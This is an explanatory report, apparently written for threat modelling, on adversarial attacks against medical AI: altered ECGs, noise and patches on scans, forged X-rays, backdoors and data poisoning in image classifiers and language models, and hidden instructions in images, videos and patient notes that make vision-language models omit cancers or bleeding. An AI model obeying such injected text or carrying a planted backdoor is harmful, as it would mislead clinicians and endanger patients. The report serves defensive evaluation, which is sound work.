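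The cardiologists saw only traces from the first attack, so their verdict doesn't apply to the second. Chen and colleagues required the injected signal to change the trace by at least a set amount so that it would work on other people's recordings. Nobody tested whether a cardiologist would notice a change of that size or read the rhythm correctly despite it. The simulation also left out the patient's skin and movement, and the attacker's equipment.

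Chen and colleagues explain why someone might subtly alter a patient's ECG instead of sending in another person's. A heartbeat's shape is nearly as individual as a fingerprint, so a service could catch a stranger's ECG by comparing it with the patient's earlier recordings. A subtle change to the patient's own trace would pass that check. The alteration has this advantage only if the service makes the comparison, which is harder with wearable sensors because, as *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) notes, movement and exercise change a person's ECG considerably.

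### An artificial signal on a volunteer

Ono and colleagues tried a live attack of the second kind, but over a wired connection instead of by electromagnetic waves. Their classifier labelled individual heartbeats and was right 93.4% of the time on test data. They calculated one signal to make any beat read as S (supraventricular) and another to make it read as V (ventricular). In simulation, the S signal succeeded 65.4% of the time and the V signal 56.2%. The V signal needed a peak of 0.4 on a scale where a whole heartbeat has a height of 1, compared with about 0.19 for the S signal.

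The researchers then made two-minute recordings of a volunteer with a healthy heart, adding a signal 40 times in each. They ran ten trials with each signal and ten with none. At the simulated rates, each trial should have produced about 26 false S beats or 22 false V beats, depending on the signal. On average, the trials produced about 5 more false S beats and 3 more false V beats than those with no signal.

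Even with no attack signal, the classifier misread about 7.8% of the volunteer's beats, nearly all of them as S. At 75 beats a minute, that is about 12 false S beats in a two-minute recording, more than twice as many as the attack added. A dishonest clinic that wanted a few premature beats on a report could have got them from this classifier without an attack. The V result is smaller but is clearer evidence that the attack works, because the classifier hardly ever misread beats as V without it.

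Ono and colleagues suggest several reasons why the attack worked less well on hardware than in simulation. Their equipment added noise and could not reproduce the attack signal exactly. They matched the signal's length to the average gap between heartbeats over five seconds, but the gap varies from beat to beat. A signal that landed on the tall spike also changed the height of the whole trace, which could affect the classifier in ways they had not planned for.

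They describe how a dishonest physician might still use the attack. Single premature atrial beats, one kind of S beat, are usually harmless, but three or four in a row can point to severe stress, a drug's side effects or possible heart failure, and could justify extra medication. They argue that only a few injections need to succeed. But those few would have to be consecutive. If one injection in eight works, independently of the others, the chance that any particular three in a row all work is about 1 in 500. The classifier's own errors would make such a run more likely, as would a device worn for days.

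The equipment was affordable, and Ono and colleagues thought that someone with moderate skill in electronics could make it small enough to hide inside a monitor. Knowledge is the larger obstacle, which is why they considered hospital insiders the most likely attackers. They say it is unclear how much hospital staff would know, but that the attack could be possible if the hospital doesn't restrict access to the model's parameters. Even an insider's attack could fail if someone trained to read the trace noticed the visible noise.

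### The 2026 journal version

A journal version of this work appeared in January 2026 with a much higher success rate. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary from an AI consulting company, gives a rate of 42.1% for faking seven V beats a minute in real-world tests. It describes a patient who does this to get a false diagnosis of cardiomyopathy (weakened heart muscle) for a fraudulent insurance claim. A vendor's summary is weak evidence for an exact figure, so a team should check the number against the journal paper before relying on it.

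On this account, the attacker, the goal and the definition of success all changed between 2021 and 2026. In 2021 the most likely attacker was an insider, and the result was measured by counting extra false beats. The 2026 attacker is a patient, who succeeds only if the number of false beats reaches a medically significant level. Frequent V beats can weaken the heart over time, and doctors usually start to worry when they make up about 10% of all beats, or seven a minute at a heart rate of 70.

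The two rates can't be compared directly because they count success in different units. Suppose the attacker had added the 2021 signal to every heartbeat, at 75 beats a minute, and it had still worked 3 times in 40. An average minute would contain five or six false V beats, and about a third of minutes would contain seven or more. Using the old signal more often and counting by the minute could therefore produce a figure not far below 42.1%. The higher percentage doesn't prove that the signal improved, though it may well have.

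The changed conclusion about patients matters more for a threat model. In 2021, patients seemed unlikely attackers because they would not know how the classifier worked. Readers of the journal version should therefore check how the patient gets that knowledge, or whether the attack no longer needs it.

The patient would also need more than seven false beats in one minute. Doctors usually measure the share of V beats over a day or longer, and they need a heart ultrasound or similar scan to diagnose cardiomyopathy. A false ECG might get the patient a prescription or a referral, but the scan would show the heart pumping normally.

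### Attacking a classifier without knowing it

An outsider who doesn't know the classifier can try a transfer attack. Jia and Liao (2025) tested this in *SCAR* with a universal perturbation, a single change meant to work on any recording. They edited files of standard 12-lead hospital ECGs, and the change altered the label of 82.46% of recordings on the network they had used to calculate it.

The attack's success rate was 58.09% on a second type of network and 30.95% on a third, below the 34.78% that a simpler method achieved. On two other public collections of ECGs, it was 29.20% and 35.38%. A change calculated from the collection with noisier recordings fooled the software on only 8.41% of recordings in the other. Someone who practises on public data can't tell in advance which of these figures applies to the commercial classifier they want to fool.

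Jia and Liao argue that an attack that has to get past a person should look like an illness rather than be invisible, because clinicians dismiss the jitter from ordinary attacks as a technical fault. Their change raises the ST segment, the stretch of trace between the QRS complex and the T wave, which is a classic sign of a heart attack. They did not choose a target label, but 90.2% of the successful attacks ended in a diagnosis of heart attack. They report that cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but do not say how many they asked or how each one answered.

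The attack could change the trace by at most 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the lead. That is about as large as the rise doctors look for when they diagnose an ST-elevation heart attack, which starts at 0.1 millivolts in most leads. If a cardiologist would also see a heart attack in the altered trace, the software has read it correctly and the recording is a forgery. A more robust classifier would not help much against that. A second ECG and the blood tests that doctors order when they suspect a heart attack would probably expose the forgery, perhaps at the next test.

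An attacker can also send altered recordings to the real classifier and learn from its answers. Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, did this using only the classifier's final decision and a limited number of queries. Their typical altered tracings looked noticeably different when placed beside the originals, although the best ones did not. The method suits a smartwatch owner, who can query the software freely, much better than a clinic that has to pay for a new ECG patch each time.

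### Changing the order of the heartbeats

*ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) describes an attack that hides dangerous beats without altering any recording. It works on monitors that keep adjusting themselves while they run. Such a monitor lists every plausible label for a beat, not just the one its classifier rates most likely. It lists a label if the label's score, which is one minus the classifier's estimated probability, is no higher than a threshold for that class. The list can therefore include V for a beat that the classifier alone would have called normal. On MIT-BIH, the monitor listed V for at least 70% of the V beats that the classifier had missed.

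The threshold changes with feedback from physicians, who check the beats and return the correct labels after a delay. If a beat turns out to be V and the monitor had left V off its list, the threshold for V rises by 0.072. If V was on the list, the threshold falls by 0.008. The feedback messages are all genuine, but the attacker delays some and lets others through early, so that the threshold is lower than it should be when the target beat arrives.

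In one case from the study, the target beat had a score of 0.906. With the messages in their proper order, the threshold was 0.959, so V was on the list. The attacker's order lowered the threshold to 0.880, and V dropped off. The difference is only slightly larger than the effect of delaying the feedback on one missed beat.

Vashagh and Vashagh tried this on two classifiers, using held-out records. They hid 4 of 6 eligible beats from one and 6 of 10 from the other, while random reordering hid 4.4% and 12%. On a second database they hid 5 of 15 from each classifier. With so few beats the rates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for 4 of 6 is 30% to 90%. When they let the attacker move each message at most four places in the queue instead of eight, the 4 successes fell to 1.

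This attacker needs full knowledge of the system and access to the network or server that carries the feedback. A physician looking at the trace would see no sign of tampering but would still see the V beat. The simulation also gives every beat its correct label within a few beats, much sooner than staff could check a continuous recording. A team whose monitor uses fixed thresholds can leave this attack out of its threat model.

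### Questions to ask of an attack paper

Before a team uses a published success rate in its threat model, it should ask:

- What could the attacker reach? An experiment on edited files is evidence about people who can edit files, such as server staff or an intruder. It is poor evidence about a patient with a patch on their chest.
- What did the attacker know? If the researchers calculated the attack on the same classifier they tested, an outsider should expect a lower rate. Where a paper reports results on several unfamiliar models, the worst one is as relevant as the best.
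- Did a person look at the altered trace, and what did the researchers ask them? Failing to notice tampering is different from getting the diagnosis wrong. The team should also check that the people saw the same signals that produced the success rate.
- Did the researchers use real hardware, on how many people, and were those people moving? One healthy volunteer is a start, but a patch has to work for two weeks on someone who showers and climbs stairs.
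- What counted as a success? It may be any wrong label, one chosen label, a single beat, or a finding that a doctor would act on. The error rate without an attack belongs next to the success rate.

Whether an attack would work can depend on whether success is measured per segment or over a longer recording. Suppose an attack makes atrial fibrillation look normal in 99% of 30-second segments, and segments are independent. An hour of atrial fibrillation contains 120 segments, so the chance of hiding them all is about 30%. If the attack works on only 74% of segments, the chance is practically zero. An attacker who wants to fake atrial fibrillation needs only one success, so even an attack that works on 1% of segments would produce at least one false episode in about 70% of hours.

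## Checking attacks on medical images and language models

A live attack on an ECG is difficult largely because the attacker has to act while the heart is beating. Scans, clinical notes and patient records are already files when software reads them, so someone who can reach the file can take as long as they like to alter it. Reaching the file is harder than altering it. Most patients can't, because they rarely handle a scan before the hospital stores it, although they can always touch an ECG patch on their own chest. Attacking a language model also takes less skill, because a written sentence may be enough to mislead it.

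### Three image classifiers

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues fooled three medical image classifiers, each with two possible answers. One checked photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer to a specialist. Another checked chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, air around a lung that can make it collapse. The third checked close-up photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The team built all three by taking ResNet-50, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and training it further on public medical images.

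The first kind of attack adds faint noise to the whole image. It calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would push the model towards the wrong answer, shifts the pixel slightly in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit ε. The team repeated these steps 20 times with ε set at 0.02 and judged by eye that the resulting images were indistinguishable from the originals.

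The second kind adds a visible patch with a computed pattern. The same patch works on any picture, in any position and at any angle, whereas the noise has to be calculated separately for each picture.

For the white-box tests, the team calculated each attack on the classifier it was meant to fool. For the black-box tests, they calculated it on a separately trained substitute with the same design. The table shows how often each classifier was still right.

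| What the classifier received | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, with patches made from the real images that the classifier had rated most strongly as the target label. The classifiers usually still gave the right answer, so the computed pattern caused far more errors than covering part of the image did. Someone who pasted a piece of another person's diseased retina onto an image of a healthy one would usually fail to fool the classifier.

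Because there are only two possible answers, any wrong answer is the one an attacker would have chosen for that image. These rates are therefore a better guide to a real attacker's chances than results from an ECG experiment that counts any wrong label as a success.

The classifiers' confidence did not reveal the attacks either. The classifiers were about 100% confident in their wrong answers to the white-box noise, and between 91% and 93% confident under the black-box noise, about the same as for unaltered images. A clinic that sent only low-confidence results to a doctor would miss nearly all of these attacks.

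The black-box figures probably overstate how well an outsider's attack would work, because the substitute model had the same design as the target. An outsider may have to guess the design, and the ECG results show how much less successful a transfer attack can be when the guess is wrong.

Chang and colleagues attacked a newer model, BiomedCLIP, which its developers trained on 15 million pairs of medical images and text. They had full knowledge of the model and used 100 images it had classified correctly. Attacks that aimed for any wrong label failed only 3% to 5% of the time, while attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label failed 32% to 37% of the time. Even an insider at the company that runs the model would therefore fail to get a specific diagnosis about a third of the time.

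### Why scans suit an attacker

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical images are easier to attack than the road scenes self-driving cars process, because technicians take X-rays and retinal photographs in fixed positions at set exposures. An attack on these images doesn't have to work from many distances and in changing light, as an attack on a road sign does.

Nearly all the most successful medical image classifiers at the time began as one of the same few models trained on everyday photographs. Researchers often publish a classifier's design so that others can review it, which helps an attacker build a good substitute.

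Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a set of diagnosis codes published in 1978, although a revised version had existed since 1990. A weakness in a hospital's image software could therefore remain for years after researchers describe it.

Human review is still the main obstacle to these attacks, but some types of scan get less of it than others. In April 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of the first image software that could diagnose without a clinician's input, for diabetic eye disease. The retinal classifier was also the easiest of the three to fool with faint black-box noise. A radiologist usually reads a chest X-ray, and would still see a pneumothorax under noise too faint to notice.

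Clinic staff who handle an image first, such as the dermatologist in the imagined insurance fraud, are best placed to add the faint noise. They would need programming skill or a ready-made tool, and a substitute model similar to the payer's. An insurer's own staff could alter images after they arrive, but a comparison with the clinic's copies would reveal the changes. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a patch on a camera lens but did not test one, since they added all their patches digitally. Anyone who looked at the image would see the patch.

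### Forged scans

A forger changes what the image shows, so even someone who reads it correctly reaches the wrong diagnosis. In 2019, researchers at Ben-Gurion University built CT-GAN, software that adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan or removes them. The altered scans misled three radiologists almost every time, and still misled them more often than not after the researchers told them about the tampering. With a hospital's permission, the team also hid a small device on its network and intercepted scans on their way from the scanner.

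CT-GAN replaces only a small region of a patient's real scan, so comparing the altered scan with earlier ones would not reveal a different person's anatomy. Building CT-GAN took considerable expertise, but anyone who can type a request into an image generator can now make a plausible two-dimensional X-ray.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of such images on 17 radiologists in six countries. Half of the 264 X-rays were genuine. The fakes came from ChatGPT, which made images of several parts of the body, and from RoentGen, a Stanford model that generates chest X-rays. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When asked afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified the images as AI-generated.

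Once they knew that some images were fake, the radiologists could tell real from fake 75% of the time on average. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% for the ChatGPT images, and years of experience made no difference. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the same images. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, did not detect all of them.

An accuracy of 75% would be little use for routine checking. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is a fake, and a radiologist is right 75% of the time about both fake and genuine images. For every 1,000 X-rays checked, the radiologist would wrongly flag about 250 genuine ones, and would still have a one in four chance of missing the fake. Looking for fakes makes more sense when there is already a reason to doubt a particular image.

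The urgent-care journal JUCM also reports that the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 92% for both fake and genuine images. Their skill would therefore help a forger, because they described a forged fracture about as well as a real one.

According to RSNA, the study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman, worries about fraudulent lawsuits over fabricated fractures and about intruders who insert images into a hospital's records. A claimant in a lawsuit would obviously gain from a forged X-ray and needs little skill to make one. But the other side can ask the hospital for the original file, compare the image with the patient's earlier X-rays or request a new X-ray. These checks have a good chance of exposing an entirely generated image, because it doesn't show a real person's bones. They are weaker if the forgery is already in the hospital's archive, but a claimant would normally need an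 intruder or a member of staff to put it there.

Hospitals also accept scans from outside, sometimes on a disc the patient brings, which is one of the few ways a patient can supply an image file. If a hospital used classifiers to prioritise these scans, it could receive a forged one without any break-in.

### Notes, codes and whole records

Some software reads clinicians' notes and assigns billing codes, and some predicts illness from a patient's whole record. Unlike faint noise in an image, any change to a word or code is visible, so an attacker has to make it look like something a clinician might have entered.

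Chang and colleagues describe an experiment by Raja and others, who made coding software less accurate by adding small typing errors to clinical notes. Doctors often write notes in a hurry, so a few more errors would not look strange. But a clinic that wants to be paid more needs the software to produce a particular code, and software that makes more mistakes will also produce codes that pay less. Another attack, MedAttacker, changed the predictions of software that estimates clinical risk by replacing selected codes in patients' records.

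The parts of a medical record should agree. A false diagnosis of kidney failure would look odd beside normal blood tests, so an attacker may have to alter several entries that different people control. A whole record is therefore harder to falsify convincingly than a single image, at least if someone compares the entries.

In Chang and colleagues' survey, 41.1% of the security studies dealt with diagnosis from images and only 2% with predicting the risk of disease. The small number of published attacks on record software is therefore poor evidence that such software is secure.

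### Backdoors in image classifiers

All the attacks so far change the input to a trained model. Someone who can add to the training data might instead plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that the model learns from poisoned examples. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, planted a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier. Their attacker has access to the training images but does not need to take part in training or know its settings. They used a public set of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. The trigger was a black square one to four pixels wide, and every image that contained it carried the same false label.

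The backdoored model assigned at least 90% confidence to the chosen disease in nearly all the images that had the trigger but not the disease. A model trained on clean data did the same for about 27% of images, though this varied widely between training runs, so some of the attack's apparent success would have occurred without it. These figures come from the point in training most favorable to the attacker.

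Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find the backdoor. Accuracy here means the chance that the model ranks an image with a disease above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. On clean images, the model scored 0.846 without a backdoor and between 0.824 and 0.851 with one, depending on the size of the trigger. A hospital that monitored the model's accuracy would also see almost no change if one image in 1,000 contained the trigger. If half of them did, the score would fall to 0.66 or lower.

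Nwadike and colleagues found that a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the model's answer might reveal the attack. On a clean X-ray the heatmap centred on the lungs, and on an X-ray with the trigger it moved to the breastbone, where the square was. A radiologist who saw this might question the result. The researchers did not test a trigger placed where the disease would normally appear, which would be harder to notice.

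The experiment's main weakness as evidence about real attackers is its scale. The researchers put the trigger on 40% of the training images, or tens of thousands of X-rays. Someone who controlled the whole dataset could do that, but a technician at one hospital could not.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that much less would be enough. It lists radiology technicians, pathology laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators as people whose ordinary access would let them insert images. In its example, 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 images to a shared dataset, and someone at one hospital adds 250 poisoned ones. These make up 0.025% of the dataset, too little for statistical checks to detect, according to the paper. But they make up about 1.25% of that hospital's contribution, so checking each hospital's images separately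 would be more likely to detect them. The example is a calculation and does not show that 250 images would plant a backdoor in an image classifier.

An insider also has to act twice, first poisoning the data and then, after the developer has trained and sold the model, putting the trigger on the image of a patient whose result they want to change. A technician who still works in the same department could do both, but has little to gain from a false result years later. A developer or supplier has better access and a clearer motive, because a company could profit for years from a model that responds to a secret mark. Chang and colleagues also mention criminals who want to disrupt a service. These attackers would not need a trigger, because they would only have to add data that make the model worse for everyone. In one study that Chang and colleagues cite, poisoning significantly reduced the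 accuracy of a shared ECG model.

### How much data it takes to poison a language model

Developers train a large language model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web, then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. An attacker can target either stage. Anyone can publish on the web, but a single author's pages are a tiny share of it.

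Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents could make a language model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the number of documents needed was about the same at every size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed for years that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, so a larger model would need more poisoned documents.

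Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

Making a model write gibberish is easier than teaching it a complicated action, but most of the attackers a clinic might list would have little reason to want gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time in the largest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters. It still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% was poisoned.

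If Hu and colleagues used the same ratio of text to model size as Souly and colleagues, 0.1% would be about 80 million tokens (pieces of words), roughly 190 times the text in 250 documents. A share of 0.0005% would be about 400,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The two results are therefore compatible, since a few hundred documents may be enough for some effect while a reliable backdoor that is useful to the attacker may take far more. Neither team used a medical model.

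*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of how hospitals should manage such models, cites a study in which small amounts of medical misinformation in the training data made harmful answers more likely, while the model still did well on common tests. The smallest share in that study was 0.001% of the training text. This attack needs no trigger, so the attacker has nothing more to do after publishing the false text.

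*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examined the later stage, fine-tuning. The researchers wrote misleading answers to real patient notes and fine-tuned several models on those answers, including GPT-4 and a model built for medicine. The answers concerned COVID-19 vaccination, prescriptions and which diagnostic tests to order. A drug maker would have a financial interest in changing prescriptions, and a testing company in changing which tests are ordered. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a clinical model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. An attacker could use a backdoor to make a very ill patient look safe and delay treatment, though it is hard to see who would profit.

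An attacker who controls the finished model doesn't need to tamper with its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts directly into a language model, and the errors spread to its answers on related questions. The attacker needs a developer's access to the model, or must republish an open model under a trustworthy name.

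The most plausible attacker depends on the stage of training. When a model trains on the public web, it is someone with a product or cause to promote who can publish at scale, such as a company that wants favourable claims about its drug. Chang and colleagues think it very likely that attackers could target a specific drug this way, because low-quality papers have already worsened software that extracts drug interactions from the literature. The attacker can't be sure that developers will keep the pages in the training data, or know when a new model will appear. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes has fewer authors to worry about, but each has more influence. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would produce 250 in under three weeks.

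### Instructions hidden in images and records

Many newer medical systems use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. The model receives the doctor's question and the patient's data together, and may treat words in the data as instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by adding a hidden instruction to the model's input. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, a substitute model, or any calculation.

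In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They added text to the question or to the image itself telling the model to report nothing wrong. The text in the image was sometimes in tiny or very faint letters. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

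| Model | No hidden instruction | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that these models missed many cancers without any attack, so a hospital should not have relied on them to rule out cancer anyway. Faint letters worked as well as obvious ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core but were much less effective on the two Claude models.

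The researchers also tried asking the models to answer ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Neither helped three of the models, but the ethical request reduced the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could measure missed cancers but not false alarms.

These models date from 2024. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy. The tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and forgotten gauze. This table gives the share of correct answers.

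| Model | No attack | False text in the question | False text shown throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least, and its answers sometimes included a warning that text in the video looked inconsistent. Text that appeared only briefly had less effect on every model. Zhang and colleagues also tested false messages about bleeding. A false message that there was none reduced accuracy on ten clips of real bleeding to between 42% and 77%. With a false message that there was bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL was right about only 3% of the clips without any. Asking the models to reason step by step improved Qwen 2.5-VL's results but worsened those of GPT-o4-mini-high.

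A surgeon watches the same video and would probably notice both the bleeding and a large false caption. Text disguised as ordinary device information was less conspicuous. It misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as the obvious caption did, but had much less effect on the Gemini models. To add such text, an attacker would have to get between the camera and the computer running the model, which suits an intruder better than a patient or a clinic.

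Other systems are much easier to reach. According to the review of medical language models, hidden instructions are often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data for tools that look up documents or act as agents, because an attacker can put the instructions in a web page or a clinical note. Clusmann and colleagues point out that images also arrive from outside providers, and that a malicious browser extension could alter a doctor's question before it reaches the model.

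Attacking a language model can take only a sentence of text, so people without technical skill can try it. A patient who could not compute a perturbation can write a sentence on a form or in a message to the clinic, and may gain an earlier appointment or a diagnosis that supports a claim. Billing staff can add text to a document that an insurer's model will read. A drug company could put instructions on a web page that a hospital's model consults. All of them can test their text on a public model first, although the target model may respond differently.

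Plain text is easy to understand, which is a drawback for the attacker. An expert may struggle to prove that someone added noise to a borderline image, but an instruction in a patient's file to report a healthy heart has no innocent explanation. Software can search for such text, and an investigator can often trace who uploaded it. Someone who expects an audit therefore has more to lose from an instruction than from subtle noise. A patient may have less to fear, particularly if no one ever opens the original file.

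Adding a language model to an ECG service can introduce this weakness even if the heartbeat classifier stays the same. Suppose the model combines the classifier's findings with the wearer's symptom diary to write a summary for the doctor. The wearer could write an instruction to the model in the diary without tampering with the patch. The classifier would still detect the wearer's atrial fibrillation, but the summary might omit it, and a doctor who read only the summary would not know about it.

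## Comparing the attack with easier ways to reach the same end

An attack can work in an experiment and still be a poor way for anyone to get what they want, so the team asks whether each person on its list would do something simpler. This question decides most cases, because few of the people described so far need the classifier to make a mistake to get what they want, such as an insurer's payment for a clinic or a certificate for a conscript.

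Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make this comparison for an example security researchers often use, in which someone alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Designing the alteration takes effort and expertise, and it may not fool the model in a real car. Someone who wants to cause a crash could instead knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works regardless of lighting.

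For an ECG service, the equivalents of knocking over the sign include:

| Simpler route | What it takes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a false billing code | Access to the claim | A payer that compares the code with the recording |
| Send in another person's recording | A relative or stranger with the right heartbeat | A comparison with the patient's earlier recordings, or a test under supervision |
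| Record many times and file the best trace | A machine that anyone at the clinic can use freely | A log of every recording, including the discarded ones |
| Forge the report | Software for editing documents | A recipient who gets the report directly from the service |
| Stop or remove the device | A moment alone with it | A record of gaps in the signal |

An attack has to be compared with easier routes that are open to the same person and lead to the same result. A patient at home can't enter a billing code, and a billing clerk can't easily put an ECG patch on someone else. Taking off the patch might hide an arrhythmia, but it can't fake one, so it is an alternative only for someone who wants to hide an arrhythmia.

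Gilmer and colleagues also discuss a forged cheque that makes a bank's software read a larger amount than the one written on it. A teller who later compared the cheque with the recorded amount would reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery that also deceives the teller might be a better choice. An ECG altered to make software report a false arrhythmia has the same weakness wherever a technician or physician reviews what the software flags, whereas a recording of another person's genuine arrhythmia would pass that review.

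### Five kinds of constraint on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers had paid too little attention to what a real attacker is free to do. They sort attackers into five classes by the inputs each attacker can use. The ECG examples in this table are not from their paper.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | ECG equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
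| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found | A patient's stored trace that must look identical to a clean copy |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past copyright software | A patient's own trace with visible noise, in which the heartbeat is still recognisable |
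| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | A relative's recording |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | Spam, which must still deliver its advertisement | A claim with any wording, as long as it bills for the chosen procedure |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Any signal that triggers a watch alert, if nobody else sees the trace |

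An attacker in the first row has the least freedom, yet most research on defences assumed something close to this case. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small limit, the ε of the standard definition. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to work under that restriction and found none. A subtle change might help an attacker, for example by escaping notice for longer, but the attacker could usually succeed with a more obvious change or by starting from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern.

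A dishonest clinic can pick patients whose traces are already borderline. It can also use what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. The AI model that Johnson and colleagues tested raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording. At that rate, a clinic that fitted 100 two-week patches would get about 17 false alarms without altering any signals, though a physician would still have to accept them.

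Carlini and colleagues defend small-change tests as a minimum, which is a good reason to run them, but passing one is weak evidence that a classifier resists other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues took the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes, and altered only the background around each digit. The digits stayed perfectly readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a random line across the image and tried again if the model still classified it correctly. It typically took six tries to fool the model.

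Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with his colleagues' view that a model with more errors should be easier to attack. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, whether it recurs, and whether other models share it. His objection is important for an ECG service because a clinic that waits for accidental errors can't choose which patient gets one, and the error may disappear when the patient repeats the test. A computed signal that worked on any patient would be more useful to a clinic that cheats every week.

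### What attackers of deployed systems do

Evidence from medicine is scarce, so the best comparison is with people who attack other classifiers every day. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The title refers to the usual white-box method, in which the attacker calculates a perturbation from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to each small change in the input.

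A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues records from its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector could not classify 9,174 pages with confidence and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, which they examined closely. The attackers had changed the style of the impersonated company's name in 25 cases, blurred its logo in 23 and cropped the page in 20. Some had left out the name or the logo. These tricks are decades old, and there was no sign that anyone had used a model to calculate them.

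They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain whether attackers guessed or calculated their changes, because the two can look alike and only the attacker would know. Their sample also contained only pages that had left the detector unsure, so the analysts would never have seen a phishing page that fooled the detector as completely as Finlayson and colleagues' white-box noise fooled their classifiers. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and often sufficient, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

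More recent papers make the same claim but add little evidence of their own. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) states that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and have not yet used attacks optimised against a model on a large scale. It relies on studies from 2023 and 2024. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the same point. The claim's appearance in all three papers therefore does not amount to three independent findings.

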